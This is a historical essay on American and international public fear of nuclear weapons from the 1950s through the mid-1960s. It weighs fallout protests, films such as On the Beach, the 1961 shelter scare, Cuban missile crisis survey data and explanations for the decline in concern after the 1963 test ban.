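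The marches spread to more countries after testing resumed in 1961. Wittner (1998) estimates in *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* that about 200,000 people took part in 44 marches in thirteen countries in the spring of 1962. Again, far more people supported the cause than marched for it. In polls in early 1963, supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons outnumbered opponents by 9 to 1 in Britain and 96 to 1 in Italy.

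### Weart's older images

Spencer Weart, who trained as a physicist before becoming a historian, thinks small doses of radiation frightened so many people because fallout matched ideas they already had about rays and forbidden knowledge. He uses the term "nuclear image" for a picture or concept that carries several meanings at once. His example in Matthews (2012), *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart*, is Godzilla, the giant reptile of Japanese film. Godzilla plainly stands for the atomic bomb, but he also recalls older stories of a monster that escapes its maker, and the destructive impulses in everyone that underlie those stories.

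In *Images of nuclear energy* (1991), Weart starts the story in 1901, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy discovered that radioactive atoms change from one element into another. Alchemists had called such a change transmutation and associated it with death, rebirth and the end of the world. Soddy knew this tradition and borrowed from it. Within a year he was saying that a man who could release the energy in atoms "could destroy the earth if he chose". H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1913.

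People also thought of radiation as a force that could heal or kill. By 1930 about 100 patent medicines contained radium, and some promised to restore youth. In the 1936 film *The Invisible Ray*, Boris Karloff played a scientist who builds a ray projector that can cure people or blast them, and who becomes a murderer after he is irradiated. Weart argues that people therefore understood the news of Hiroshima through ideas they already had, and that public views of nuclear energy just afterwards were much the same as before the war. Crease, in *Nuclear fear revisited*, highlights the same continuity, noting that the plots of nuclear-disaster stories closely resemble those of disaster stories from before the nuclear age.

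In Weart's account, fallout from the tests of the 1950s removed the hopeful part of this mixture. Many people came to see radiation as a wholly evil pollution, even while doctors went on using it against cancer. Most people had preferred not to think about nuclear war, but they felt they had to do something about a poison drifting into their homes. Weart calls fallout "a stalking-horse" for nuclear war, because most protest leaders knew fallout was far from a leading cause of death and hoped a test ban would slow the arms race.

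Boyer explains the fear of these years mainly by what governments did. They built hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, tested in the open air, ran air-raid drills in schools and came close to war over Berlin. He treats the decade's films as a result of the fear, and traces their mutant monsters to worry about genetic damage. Weart thinks old stories also shaped the new fears.

The films give each of them some support. In *Them!*, one of Boyer's examples, giant ants emerge from the atomic test site in New Mexico. It was released in June 1954, so its makers must have planned it before anyone had heard of the *Lucky Dragon*. Another of his examples, *The Blob*, is about a monster that arrives in a meteorite. On the other hand, *Godzilla* opened in Japan eight months after the Bikini test and begins with the destruction of a ship, which Japanese audiences would almost certainly have connected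 with the *Lucky Dragon*.

Letters and columns from the time fit Weart's theory better than the films do. In May 1955 the *Los Angeles Times* printed a piece suggesting that radioactivity might produce a race of people who were superintelligent or lived for 150 years. A few days later Irene Burke wrote to the paper that her future children "might be monsters or freaks". Geneticists expected mutations to do harm, but nothing in their work suggested a super-race or monsters. Both ideas make sense if people thought of radiation as a magic ray.

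But the images had been in circulation for half a century, so they cannot explain why the fear grew when it did. An event must have set it off, and Boyer has good evidence on the timing. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons jumped in 1954. Opposition to testing then grew when Soviet-American tension eased and shrank when it increased. This counts against the idea that fallout stood in for fear of war, because opposition should then have grown when war seemed close. Frightened people may have disliked fallout as much as ever but decided that their country needed the tests. Politics also affected protest abroad. Two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the New Zealand newspaper Press, in *"Mounting Danger" From Fallout* (1961), quoted another paper's complaint of an "eloquent silence" from countries where people had demonstrated against earlier tests.

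A survey could have helped settle the matter by asking people about fallout and about a chemical pollutant that was equally dangerous, hard to avoid and prominent in the news. If people feared fallout much more, the most likely reason would be their associations with radiation, as Weart says. If they feared both about equally, secrecy and a risk imposed without consent would be enough to explain the alarm. No such survey from the 1950s seems to exist. The two explanations also overlap, since Weart told Matthews that distrust of the authorities lies at the root of much nuclear anxiety.

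### Whether the public shared the images

Films and novels are uncertain evidence of what the public felt, and some atomic imagery was not frightening. Inside Science's *How Culture Wrestled with the Atomic Age* mentions cinnamon sweets called atomic fireballs, on sale by 1954, and the swimsuit named after Bikini.

*The Fallout Protection Booklet* (Berlo, Bettinghaus and colleagues, 1963) gives more direct evidence of public belief, from a December 1961 telephone survey of 3,514 people in eight American cities. Berlo and colleagues warned that the sample was not statistically representative of the country, though the answers were similar from city to city and resembled those in national surveys.

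Seventy-seven percent of these people thought that if bombs missed their community, fallout would kill them or make them sick. Only 48 percent feared death or injury from the blast, and 39 percent from fire. Seventy-four percent agreed that "you can not see fallout", which the researchers counted as a mistake. Dangerous fallout near an explosion looks like ash or dust, as the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* had found. The mistake fits Weart's idea that people pictured an invisible ray, but fallout from distant tests is invisible, and newspapers had been writing about that kind for seven years.

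The fear of fallout shown in the films was widespread among people in these cities, but most of them rejected the idea that a nuclear war would end the world. Thirty-nine percent thought it would destroy all food and the means of producing it, and 27 percent thought it would contaminate the water so badly that almost everyone would die before it was fit to drink. Only 11 percent believed that any exposure to radiation was fatal, and 79 percent expected law and order to return after an attack.

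### "On the Beach"

The best-known story about universal death was *On the Beach*, Nevil Shute's 1957 novel, which Stanley Kramer filmed in 1959. A nuclear war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and air currents are slowly carrying the radiation towards Australia, where the last people wait to die. An American submarine surfaces in San Francisco Bay and finds the city unbombed but contaminated. Audiences watched this scene in silence, according to History News Network's *'And The World Went Crazy'*. At the end, many Australians choose suicide over radiation sickness.

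The story took the fear of fallout to its extreme, with contamination alone killing the last survivors. It was a poor forecast, because the radioactivity of ordinary fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. After two weeks it is about a thousandth of its level at one hour, and most of it would decay long before the wind could carry it to Australia. Shute got round this by having the warring countries use bombs packed with cobalt, which produce fallout that stays radioactive for years, but no country is known to have built such an arsenal.

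The Eisenhower administration took the film *On the Beach* seriously. The studio planned premieres for 17 December 1959 in the United States and fifteen cities abroad, including Moscow, according to National Archives' *Preparing for the release of "On the Beach"* (2017). On 4 December the United States Information Agency, which ran American publicity overseas, told its posts how to answer questions about the film. The cabinet discussed the film a week later. At the end of the month the agency sent more guidance, including answers from the Atomic Energy Commission on the film's scientific errors, according to National Archives' *More on preparing for the release of "On the Beach"* (2025).

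Officials worried about two opposite reactions to the film. The civil defence director, Leo Hoegh, told the cabinet that it was "very harmful because it produced a feeling of utter hopelessness", which would discourage people from preparing for an attack. The Information Agency and the State Department thought its emotional appeal might lead audiences to demand "radical solutions" instead of disarmament with safeguards. They also objected to the suicides in the film, and insisted that people would have the strength to try to survive.

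There is little sign that the film had either effect on a large scale. A big majority already wanted the moratorium to continue before most people could have seen the film. Two years later, 89 percent of the people Berlo and colleagues interviewed agreed that a person has a duty to live as long as possible. Seventy-six percent thought that shelters would give people beyond the reach of the blast at least some chance of escaping serious radiation sickness. Nobody compared people who had seen the film with people who had not, so it may have affected some viewers. The documents are better evidence of the government's fears than of how audiences felt.

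### The shelter scare of 1961

Hoegh's agency had trouble interesting the public long before *On the Beach*. In the early 1950s, civil defence officials had recommended blast shelters. Hydrogen bombs made these look useless near a target, so officials planned to evacuate the cities instead, but fallout would have caught the evacuees in the open. By 1958 officials were advising families to build fallout shelters at home at their own expense. A Detroit company that included shelters in its new houses had difficulty selling the idea until it advertised the shelters as wine cellars.

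Many people ignored the national drills too. In *Charade of Civil Defense*, Meisler described the drill of 3 May 1960, in which three imaginary bombs headed for New York. The authorities had approved the men's bar of the Waldorf-Astoria as a shelter, and 100 customers went on drinking there. One company declared its 400 employees "automatically dead" and kept them at work.

President Kennedy made shelters an urgent issue in 1961. He called for a stronger civil defence programme in May, and in July, during the Berlin crisis, he told a television audience that neglecting it would be a failure of responsibility. Congress approved the extra $207 million he asked for. In September *Life* printed a letter from him encouraging families to prepare, along with articles claiming that shelters could save 97 out of 100 Americans. The editors backed away from that claim four months later. Huge numbers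 of frightened people asked the government for advice, and officials hurriedly produced a booklet and distributed 35 million copies through schools, post offices and newspapers.

Yet Robey and other historians agree that few families built a shelter, though they have no reliable count. People could take the free booklet without being willing to pay for a shelter. The government had distributed about 500 million civil defence publications between 1950 and mid-1961 without persuading many people to build anything, so the 35 million copies of the booklet are weak evidence of how many people were frightened, or even of how many read it.

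Cost was the most obvious obstacle. In the December 1961 survey, 67 percent said that shelters cost more than most families could afford, and 73 percent said that an adequate one would cost at least $300. The researchers counted the $300 answer as an error, since official pamphlets said that $150 was enough. But the *Buffalo Evening News* had found the year before that a basic shelter cost about $185 if a family built it and about $750 if a contractor did, so the $300 answer was right for families that hired a contractor.

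Fifty-two percent of respondents agreed that parents had a duty to build a shelter for their children, but 59 percent thought the owner would have to defend it against neighbours trying to break in. Sixty-four percent expected a long stay underground to drive many people insane.

The booklet also came late. The government issued it around New Year 1962, two months after the tank confrontation in Berlin. When Berlo and colleagues interviewed people in December, 34 percent thought a major war was likely and 62 percent thought it unlikely.

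## How frightened people were during the Cuban missile crisis

Kennedy revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba on television on Monday, 22 October 1962, ten months after Berlo and colleagues' survey, and Khrushchev agreed to remove them the following Sunday. People interviewed in two Illinois communities that weekend were following the news and often worried, but very few had changed anything in their lives. Popular histories, by contrast, treat the week as the height of nuclear fear and usually describe Americans as close to panic.

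### The case for near-panic

Mark Chesler and Richard Schmuck studied students' reactions to the crisis at the University of Michigan, and Smith quotes some of the answers. One student felt "numb, afraid, and helpless", another expected "a real doozie of a war", and a third felt that everything they were doing had become meaningless. Törnqvist (1964) summarised the study for Sweden's psychological-defence board in *Kubakrisen och studenterna* and noted that there was very little research on how people react to a threat of war.

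On 24 October, The Harvard Crimson (1962) reported that student editors across the country had found their campuses "shocked and stunned". The editors could not remember an issue that had caused so much discussion, and a protest meeting at Berkeley drew crowds of 800 to 1,500. Twenty years later, The Harvard Crimson recalled that George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had helped develop the atomic bomb, had cancelled his classes at the peak of the crisis, and that a few Harvard students had left with a group from Yale for holiday homes in northern New England.

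Newspapers also reported that people were rushing to buy food. According to the publisher's description of George's *Awaiting Armageddon* (2004), supermarket shelves were cleared and an estimated ten million Americans fled their homes. Smith quotes a man who later recalled that his parents moved his bed into their room because, his father said, "this may be the last night we ever spend alive together". Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* (2002) describes fear sweeping through homes and cities, and The Saturday Evening Post's *Nuclear Showdown* describes people "glued to their television sets" and crowding into churches.

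These accounts leave little doubt that some people were terrified, but they don't show how many. The student editors also said the general feeling on campus was that total war would not happen. Some of the best-known statements of fear come from officials, who knew more than the public did. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, for example, thought he might never see another Saturday night.

### What people in two Illinois communities said

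In March 1962 the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) tested a questionnaire on happiness and mental health in four small Illinois communities. When the crisis began, its researchers saw a chance to compare the same people before and during a war scare. They returned to the most prosperous and the most economically depressed of the four, repeating many of the questions and adding some about Cuba. Between 27 October and 4 November they interviewed 547 of the 1,126 people who had taken part there in March. Caplovitz's *In the Shadows of the Bomb* (1963) was the original report, and Smith returned to the data forty years later.

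Almost everyone had heard the news. Seventy-nine percent had heard Kennedy's speech, and about as many could say that Soviet missile bases were the reason for it. The share who had thought about "the atomic bomb or fallout" in the past week rose from 28 percent in March to 65 percent, and the share who had often thought about it quadrupled. The interviewers had asked only what was on people's minds, so these increases show that more people were thinking about the subject, though Caplovitz calls them a rise in worry.

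People's routines changed much less. Thirty-six percent said the week had been different from most weeks, but only 11 percent gave Cuba as a reason. About a quarter said they had watched more television than usual. When interviewers asked people whether they had done or avoided anything because of Cuba, 11.5 percent said yes. A third of those, or about 4 percent of the whole sample, had done something for their safety or survival. One was a mother whose children had brought home a typed list of emergency supplies for a family of four. She bought some of the supplies and put them in the basement.

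The answers about feelings were mixed. These are some of the comparisons with March, in percent:

| Answer | March 1962 | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Thought about the bomb or fallout | 28 | 65 |
| Thought about money | 87 | 76 |
| Thought about health | 67 | 52 |
| Thought about death | 37 | 29 |
| Felt on top of the world | 46 | 31 |
| Felt depressed or very unhappy | 30 | 29 |
| Felt nervous or tense | 51 | 54 |
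| Had headaches | 47 | 41 |
| Were "very happy" these days | 23 | 28 |

People had fewer pleasant feelings than in March but about as many unpleasant ones, and slightly more of them called themselves very happy. Among men aged 25 to 49, the share who had trouble sleeping rose from 33 to 39 percent. Twenty-one percent of the drinkers who answered said they had drunk more than usual, and 4 percent said less. Interviewers were instructed to ask only people who had taken a drink that week, so the drinking figures leave out anyone who had stopped and are weaker evidence of stress than they seem.

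NORC prepared the new questions in a great hurry and, as Caplovitz regretted, forgot to ask how worried people had been at the height of the crisis. The closest substitute combined answers about whether most people the respondent had talked to were very worried and whether those people felt as the respondent did. By this measure, a little over a third of the sample were very worried and 30 percent were not. More than half also said Kennedy's speech had left them disturbed that things had got so bad.

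Only about 3 percent of people named surviving a war as the thing most on their minds, while another 33 percent mentioned Cuba or the international situation in general. Smith concludes from the 3 percent figure that few worries centred on nuclear war. This relies too much on how NORC sorted the answers, since many of the 33 percent may have been thinking of war without saying so.

Forty-five percent of respondents thought the Cuban situation had reduced the chance of war, and 28 percent thought it had increased the chance. Thirty-eight percent expected a war within the next few years. The questionnaire's wording was "a war", not "a world war", so this figure probably includes people who expected a smaller war.

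### How much the Illinois survey can show

Two small Midwestern communities cannot represent the whole country. Their residents had less reason to expect a bomb than people in Washington or New York, and Caplovitz warned that city people might have reacted differently. The comparison with March is also weak, because people may feel different in March and October for reasons unrelated to Cuba.

The biggest problem with the NORC survey is its timing. NORC interviewed only 76 people on 27 and 28 October, and Radio Moscow announced Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles on the morning of the 28th. Some of those 76 people must have known that the worst was over, as did nearly everyone interviewed later. The interviewers asked about the past week, but people may already have forgotten how nervous they had been.

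To check this, Caplovitz compared people by date of interview. He counted them as highly worried if they showed at least two of four signs, such as mentioning Cuba before the interviewer did or having felt disturbed by the speech. Forty-nine percent of the sample met this test. He was surprised that the share was only ten percentage points lower in the last four days of interviewing than in the first two.

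The early group was so small that the true fall could have been twice the ten points measured or close to zero, so the fall doesn't show how much relief changed the answers. Relief also need not have affected two of the four signs. One came from a question about the past week or so, which still included the crisis for most people, and the other from a question about their first reaction to Kennedy's proposals. Among high-school graduates, 65 percent of those interviewed in the first two days were highly worried, compared with 47 percent in the last four. People with less schooling were about as worried at the end as at the beginning. The early figure for graduates comes from only 34 people, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

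Without the March interviews, the survey would have made the crisis look more distressing than it was. People interviewed at the start of the period were less happy than those interviewed at the end, but they had also been less happy in March. They were more often old, poor or less educated, probably because interviewers found such people at home more easily.

The survey is still good evidence against the most dramatic claims, such as that ten million Americans left home. The United States had about 186 million people in 1962, so that would have been more than 5 percent of the population. In Illinois, only about 4 percent of adults took any safety measure, including buying supplies. More people may have fled the big cities, but a national figure of ten million would need strong evidence of its own.

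### The national polls before and after

No pollster is known to have asked a national sample during the week of the crisis whether they expected a war. Smith thinks the fear of war probably peaked then, but he says no national data confirm it.

After Kennedy's speech, Gallup carried out a one-night poll of 553 adults who had heard it, according to Gallup's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002). Eighty-four percent approved of the blockade and 4 percent disapproved. These figures do not measure fear, but an earlier poll helps to explain the approval. In September, about half of Americans had thought that sending troops to overthrow the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, would probably lead to all-out war with the Soviet Union. Gallup's editors concluded that the blockade had eased the frustration of people who wanted to do something about Cuba without going to war.

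Gallup also asked people to name the country's most important problem. Foreign affairs made up 35 percent of the answers in June 1962 and 72 percent in November, almost as high as in the weeks before Pearl Harbor. Smith's text dates the low point to August, but his table gives 51 percent for that month. Foreign affairs had reached 65 percent by late September, so about four-fifths of the rise came before Americans knew about the missiles. Soviet arms shipments to Cuba were already in the news, and Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow not to send offensive weapons.

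Cuba alone accounted for 24 percent of the answers in September, 25 percent in a poll that was under way when Kennedy spoke, and 31 percent in November. About another quarter of the November answers were about the Cold War or the threat of war. In January 1963 NORC asked a national sample which of eight issues was the most important. Twenty-four percent chose the danger of a world war, and 31 percent chose communism in the United States. Forty-one percent chose fallout shelters as the least important, which suggests that the shelter scare of 1961 had mostly faded.

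By April 1963 only 5 percent of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure Gallup recorded in the 1950s and 1960s. Twenty-four percent expected one within five years, and Gallup recorded lower figures for that question only in May and August 1959. Gallup had started asking the one-year question only of people who expected a war within five years, but this probably made little difference. In both the 1963 poll and the New Year 1955 poll, taken before the change, about one in five of those who expected a war within five years expected it within one.

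### Calm, numb or relieved

The Illinois answers could mean that people had been calm all along, that they had gone numb, or that they had been frightened but felt relieved by the time an interviewer arrived.

The strongest evidence that people stayed calm is about what they did. Relief can change how people describe last week's feelings, but it is less likely to make them forget leaving town or filling the basement with tinned food. However, calm behaviour can hide fear, especially if people see nothing useful to do. Robey (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, an essay excerpted by the history site Bunk, points out that people who called civil defence officials learned that public shelters were few and lacked supplies. Someone told this might well have gone to work as usual and still been terrified. More than a third of the Illinois sample were very worried, so many people were calm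 only in their behaviour.

Robey prefers to explain the muted response as psychic numbing after too many crises. The loss of pleasant feelings fits this explanation. The fall in thoughts about death could also fit, since numb people might avoid the subject, but people also thought less about money, health, work and all the other personal matters on the list, and thoughts about health fell twice as far as thoughts about death. Caplovitz suggests the simpler explanation that the crisis took people's minds off their own troubles.

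The share of people who had thought about the bomb also more than doubled, and three-quarters of the sample had spent at least some time talking about Cuba. Numbing should have made people think and talk less about the danger. Of those who had talked about Cuba, 41 percent said it made them feel better and 5 percent said it made them feel worse. Some people surely did go numb, as one of the Michigan students said, but the survey gives little sign that most did.

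There is direct evidence that people felt relieved. When asked, 54.5 percent said they were less worried than when they first heard the news, and 6 percent said they were more worried. Relief also explains why so many thought the crisis had made war less likely, a belief that would have made little sense while Soviet ships were approaching the blockade. It cannot explain why so few people had done anything for their safety.

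Most likely, people in these communities followed the crisis closely and a large minority were very worried, but almost everyone went on with their lives until the news improved. The survey probably understates how frightened they were on the worst days, but it is much less likely to have missed a panic.

### Why people remember more fear than the polls found

Part of the difference comes from who tells the story. A person whose parents moved his bed that night has more to say at an anniversary than one who spent the evening as usual. Students and officials also left more written testimony than people in small Illinois communities. Later disclosures about how close the two sides had come to war may have led people to remember the week as more frightening than it was at the time. Smith quotes the Soviet army's chief of operations, Anatoly Gribkov, as saying that catastrophe had been "hanging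 by a thread", but ordinary Americans in 1962 did not have his information.

The surveys missed most of the days when fear was probably greatest, so memories of fear may be accurate for some evenings that no interviewer recorded. People may also remember their own fear correctly, even if they were not typical.

Americans later remembered the crisis with pride as well as dread. In a 1974 Harris poll, 53 percent called Kennedy's handling of it a proud moment in American history and 18 percent called it a dark one.

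### Why fear fell before the treaty

Smith concludes that the outcome of the missile crisis lowered the fear of war. This is plausible, but the polls cannot show how much of the fall it caused, because Gallup's five-year series has no reading between September 1961, when 53 percent expected a world war, and April 1963. Some of the fall probably happened before the crisis, since the share of Americans who saw "much danger" of a world war dropped from 49 percent in June 1961 to 37 percent a year later. The Partial Test Ban Treaty cannot explain the low expectation of war in April 1963, because the three governments signed it four months later.

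The end of the crisis gave people several reasons to feel safer. They had watched the two governments confront each other directly and avoid war. They also thought their own side had won. In a December 1962 poll, 45 percent expected Soviet power to decline in the coming year and 37 percent expected it to increase. This was the only time between 1960 and 1980 that more people expected a decline than an increase. In the same poll, 61 percent thought a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was possible, up from 53 percent in January.

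The months after the crisis were also quieter. In Mueller's analysis, the previous two months of news best predicted expectations of war. Kennedy lifted the blockade on 21 November 1962, so by April the crisis was well outside that period. On this evidence, Americans would probably have become less fearful in the spring of 1963 even without test ban negotiations.

People still saw a danger after the crisis. In February 1963, 59 percent considered the situation in Cuba a serious threat to world peace. According to Lyons, only 5 percent of people polled several months after the crisis rated their chances of surviving an all-out nuclear war as very good. People now thought a war was less likely, but they still expected it to be terrible.

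Optimism about relations with Moscow did not rise immediately after the treaty was signed on 5 August. The share of respondents who thought a peaceful settlement possible had already dropped to 48 percent in June, and it was 44 percent in mid-August. The June and August questions had identical wording, but the December question asked about differences between Russia and "the West", which may have made agreement seem easier. The way the missile crisis ended led first to a lower expectation of war and later to the treaty.

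## Why public concern faded after 1963 while arsenals grew

Americans had become less afraid of war by April 1963, and over the following year many stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons. Around the time the Senate approved the test ban treaty, on 24 September, the columnist David Lawrence wrote that the country had a new word for its mood, "euphoria", and the radical journalist I. F. Stone wrote that peace had "broken out". Many people expected the treaty to begin a process that would end the nuclear danger. In January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the acute concern of a year earlier had not lasted and that the public had turned to other things.

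### How far concern fell

Boyer reported in his 1984 article that 64 percent of Americans in 1959 listed war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, and that only 16 percent did by 1965. When a 1969 Gallup poll asked for the two or three most important problems, 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war and 63 percent mentioned Vietnam.

The figures for 1959 (64 percent) and 1965 (16 percent) probably come from different questions. Boyer's note cites two books for them without saying which figure comes from which. They are a volume of Gallup's collected polls and *Hopes and Fears of the American People* (Cantril and Roll, 1971), which belongs to a line of surveys started by the psychologist Hadley Cantril. Cantril's question, according to World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965): study ZZ 1960*, asked people to describe in their own words their fears and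 worries for their country's future. World Database of Happiness' *Study Cantril (1965): study US 1959* lists an American survey of 1,549 adults in the right year. It would be surprising if 64 percent had called war the most urgent problem in 1959, when no more than 31 percent in any Gallup poll expected a world war within five years. It would be much less surprising if 64 percent mentioned war when asked what they feared. The 64 percent is therefore probably Cantril's figure and the 16 percent Gallup's.

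If so, part of the 48-point fall comes from the change of question, but we can't tell from the two figures how much. Answers to Gallup's question also change sharply with the news. Smith shows that typically fewer than 5 percent named Cuba as the most important problem from 1959 until 1961, compared with 24 percent in September 1962, so one reading from 1965 is a poor guide to the whole year. The 1969 figure is stronger evidence that the subject had become less salient, because people could name several problems and almost nobody named nuclear war. Some who left it off their short lists may still have thought it dangerous.

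Other signs that concern declined don't depend on how pollsters worded their questions. The number of articles about nuclear weapons in American magazines, which had jumped in 1954, dropped steeply after 1963. Writers also produced far fewer science-fiction stories about nuclear war. The Student Peace Union, a campus group founded in 1959, had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions. Only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

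Boyer also quotes many complaints about public indifference. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the late 1960s of "something like a conspiracy of silence", and a sociologist who studied student attitudes concluded in 1973 that the bomb was "a dead issue". In 1976 Norman Cousins found the protests against testing "far off and almost unreal". Several of these witnesses were campaigners who wanted more attention for their cause, and Boyer worked for the movement to freeze nuclear arms in the early 1980s. They may overstate the apathy, but the count of delegates and the drop in magazine articles support their accounts.

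Some interest survived. In 1965 more than 2,000 people attended a conference on peace in New York, where Pauling and other veterans of the test ban campaign spoke. When a power failure blacked out much of the Northeast on the evening of 9 November 1965, many people concluded that a nuclear war had started, which suggests they had not forgotten the danger even if they rarely thought about it. In his 1998 collection, Boyer softened his earlier account, writing that engagement with the nuclear threat had "somewhat diminished" but had by no means disappeared. His main exception is popular writers on Bible prophecy, who continued to discuss atomic war throughout these years.

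Protest outside the United States seems to have declined later. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* reports that half a million people in twenty countries joined antinuclear marches in 1964, two and a half times as many as in 1962. The campaign then ended within a few years. A worldwide total can hide opposite trends in different countries, and marchers are a small and unusual part of any public. Still, the treaty applied to everyone, so if it had been enough by itself to end protest, the 1964 marches should have been smaller.

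One likely reason for the difference is that the two movements had asked for different things. The American movement mainly wanted a test ban, and the 1963 treaty gave it most of one. The British movement wanted its government to give up nuclear weapons altogether, and the treaty brought that no closer.

### What went on underground and in the missile silos

Boyer notes that the American government carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some of them with bombs fifty times as powerful as Hiroshima's. The comparison exaggerates the increase, because the moratorium had stopped all American tests for nearly three of the earlier five years, but it does show that the treaty had not slowed weapons development. Bernard Feld, an arms-control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an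 arms-control disaster".

The most important new weapon was the missile with several warheads, each of which could hit a separate target. The United States began to deploy such missiles in 1970. Boyer puts the maximum at sixteen warheads per missile, while the submarine missile Poseidon could carry fourteen. The number of warheads on American long-range missiles therefore rose steeply while the country's total stockpile shrank. In 1972 the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) held each side for five years to the missile launchers it already had or was building, but did not limit the number of warheads on a missile. The Swedish disarmament negotiator Alva Myrdal complained that the talks had "institutionalized" the arms race.

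### When each possible cause began

Rabinowitch was already describing the decline in public concern by early 1964, so anything that began in 1965 or later may have prolonged it but cannot have started it. A cause that was just as strong in 1957 as in 1967 cannot by itself explain why people behaved so differently in those two years.

| Possible cause | When it began or grew | New around 1963? |
|---|---|---|
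| Psychic numbing | as soon as people had to live with the bomb | no |
| Influence of the military and its suppliers | early 1950s | no |
| A lower perceived risk of war | end of the missile crisis in 1962, treaty in 1963 | yes |
| Tests out of sight | 1963 | yes |
| Student radicals' break with older campaigners | 1960 to 1963 | yes |
| The promise of civilian nuclear power | 1953, with much more publicity from the mid-1960s | partly |
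| The Vietnam War | escalation from February 1965 | no, except for some activists |
| Deterrence as a publicly explained doctrine | about 1967 | no |
| Fear of reactors in place of fear of war | mostly the 1970s | no |

### Numbing, powerlessness and the arms industry

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist at Yale, developed the idea of psychic numbing from interviews with survivors of Hiroshima, and set it out in an article in 1964 and at length in *Death in Life* (1968). He thought the survivors had carried on by shutting off much of their capacity to feel. He then applied the idea to people who had never experienced an atomic attack but lived with the possibility of one. In his view, most people accept their own deaths partly because they expect to live on in some sense through their children, their work or nature, which he called "symbolic immortality". A nuclear war could destroy all of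 these at once. Lifton thought people could not face that loss, so they pushed what they knew out of mind and deadened their feelings to get through an ordinary day.

Fiske reports that survivors of Hiroshima describe almost nothing but human misery, whereas Americans who imagine a nuclear war talk more about general ruin and wrecked buildings. This contrast bears on Lifton's comparison. It could mean that Americans had numbed themselves to the human side of nuclear war, but it could equally mean that people describe an event in less detail when they have never been through it.

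Boyer takes seriously Lifton's idea that people grow numb to a threat too large to face, but points out that it cannot account for alternating periods of activism and apathy. The nuclear threat was too large to face in both 1957 and 1967, yet fallout alarmed much of the country in 1957, while few people mentioned the threat in 1967. Something else must have made it easier to grow numb in 1967.

Lifton's idea of numbing also does not explain why far fewer people told pollsters they expected a war in April 1963 than during the Berlin crisis. A numb person still believes that the danger exists but no longer feels much about it, so numbing could explain only why people who still expected war stopped worrying about it.

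Fiske's explanation is that people felt unable to prevent a nuclear war, but they seem to have felt that way in every decade. This would explain a decline in concern only if people had felt more powerful before 1963 than afterwards. Some may have, because for six years campaigners could ask their supporters to press for a test ban, which governments might realistically grant. After 1963 campaigners had no demand as simple. No poll seems to have measured whether people's sense of their own influence changed.

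Others blamed the Defense Department and the companies that built its weapons. One advocate of arms control wrote in 1970 of the Pentagon's "in-house steam roller". Boyer grants that these interests were huge and had their own ways of reaching the public, but he rejects them as a full explanation for the same reason he rejects numbing. They had been about as powerful since the early 1950s, yet had not kept the public calm about fallout. It is also unclear whether they wanted a calm public, because fear of Soviet missiles helped to sell American weapons.

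### A lower risk of war

The simplest explanation is that people thought war had become less likely. After the missile crisis the two governments stopped threatening each other over Berlin and Cuba and began to sign agreements. Besides the test ban and SALT I, they agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of space and off the ocean floor, and in 1968 they signed a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. By 1975, 99 states had joined it.

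Mueller found that Soviet conciliation lowered the expectation of war if it lasted, which fits this explanation. He writes that a lasting conciliatory phase began after 1963 and that the public moved easily from the Cold War into détente, the calmer relations of the following decade. He cannot test this with his main poll series because pollsters had almost stopped asking the question it tracks.

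Other polls show that Americans also came to see China, rather than Russia, as the main enemy. In 1961, when asked which country would be the greater threat to world peace by 1970, 49 percent said Russia and 32 percent said China. By the end of 1964, 20 percent said Russia and 59 percent said China. China had tested its first atomic bomb that October but had no missile that could reach the United States.

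Some critics thought the treaties gave a false picture of progress. In 1974 Jerome Spingarn, a former adviser to the American disarmament agency, called them "cosmetics" for the two superpowers and said they dealt grandly with trivial or non-existent threats. Samuel Day, who had succeeded Rabinowitch at the *Bulletin*, thought the elaborate staging of the talks had persuaded many people that the danger was shrinking. The later treaties probably helped keep the public calm, but they came after public concern had begun to fade, so only the missile crisis and the test ban could have helped start the decline.

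In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner (2013) says that many activists, like the general public, concluded that the test ban and better relations with Moscow had ended the era of nuclear crisis. Others were exhausted after a decade of campaigning and went back to private life. Wittner dates the dramatic decline to the mid-1960s, slightly later than Boyer, probably because he counts movements in many countries.

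### Tests out of sight

People can worry about nuclear weapons even when they do not expect a war. In August 1959 few Americans expected a world war, yet the strontium in their children's milk alarmed many of them. After the 1963 test ban treaty, Soviet and American tests no longer added to that strontium, and people who had stopped expecting a war had much less reason to think about the bomb.

Boyer calls this a loss of immediacy. Newspapers no longer had a series of visible explosions to report, and the government said less about civil defence. Novelists and film-makers turned to other subjects, so the public had fewer reminders and wanted fewer such stories. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that people scarcely thought about missiles because missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled". The subject was also hard to put on television. Even the names of the weapons, such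 as Minuteman, Poseidon, Hound Dog and Davy Crockett, brought to mind American history, Greek myth or popular slang more readily than a burning city.

The move to underground testing could explain why public attention fell, since both happened in the same months, and why people worried less about fallout. It does not explain why the expectation of war fell, because that had already happened by April 1963, when governments could still legally test in the open air and fallout was close to its peak.

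Boyer also includes familiarity under this heading. He quotes Bernard Baruch's December 1946 warning that time "habituates us to existing conditions" and makes them seem less threatening. Familiarity is a weaker explanation than the end of visible tests. People grow used to a danger gradually, so concern should have declined slowly from 1945 onwards. Instead it rose for much of the 1950s, then dropped within about a year.

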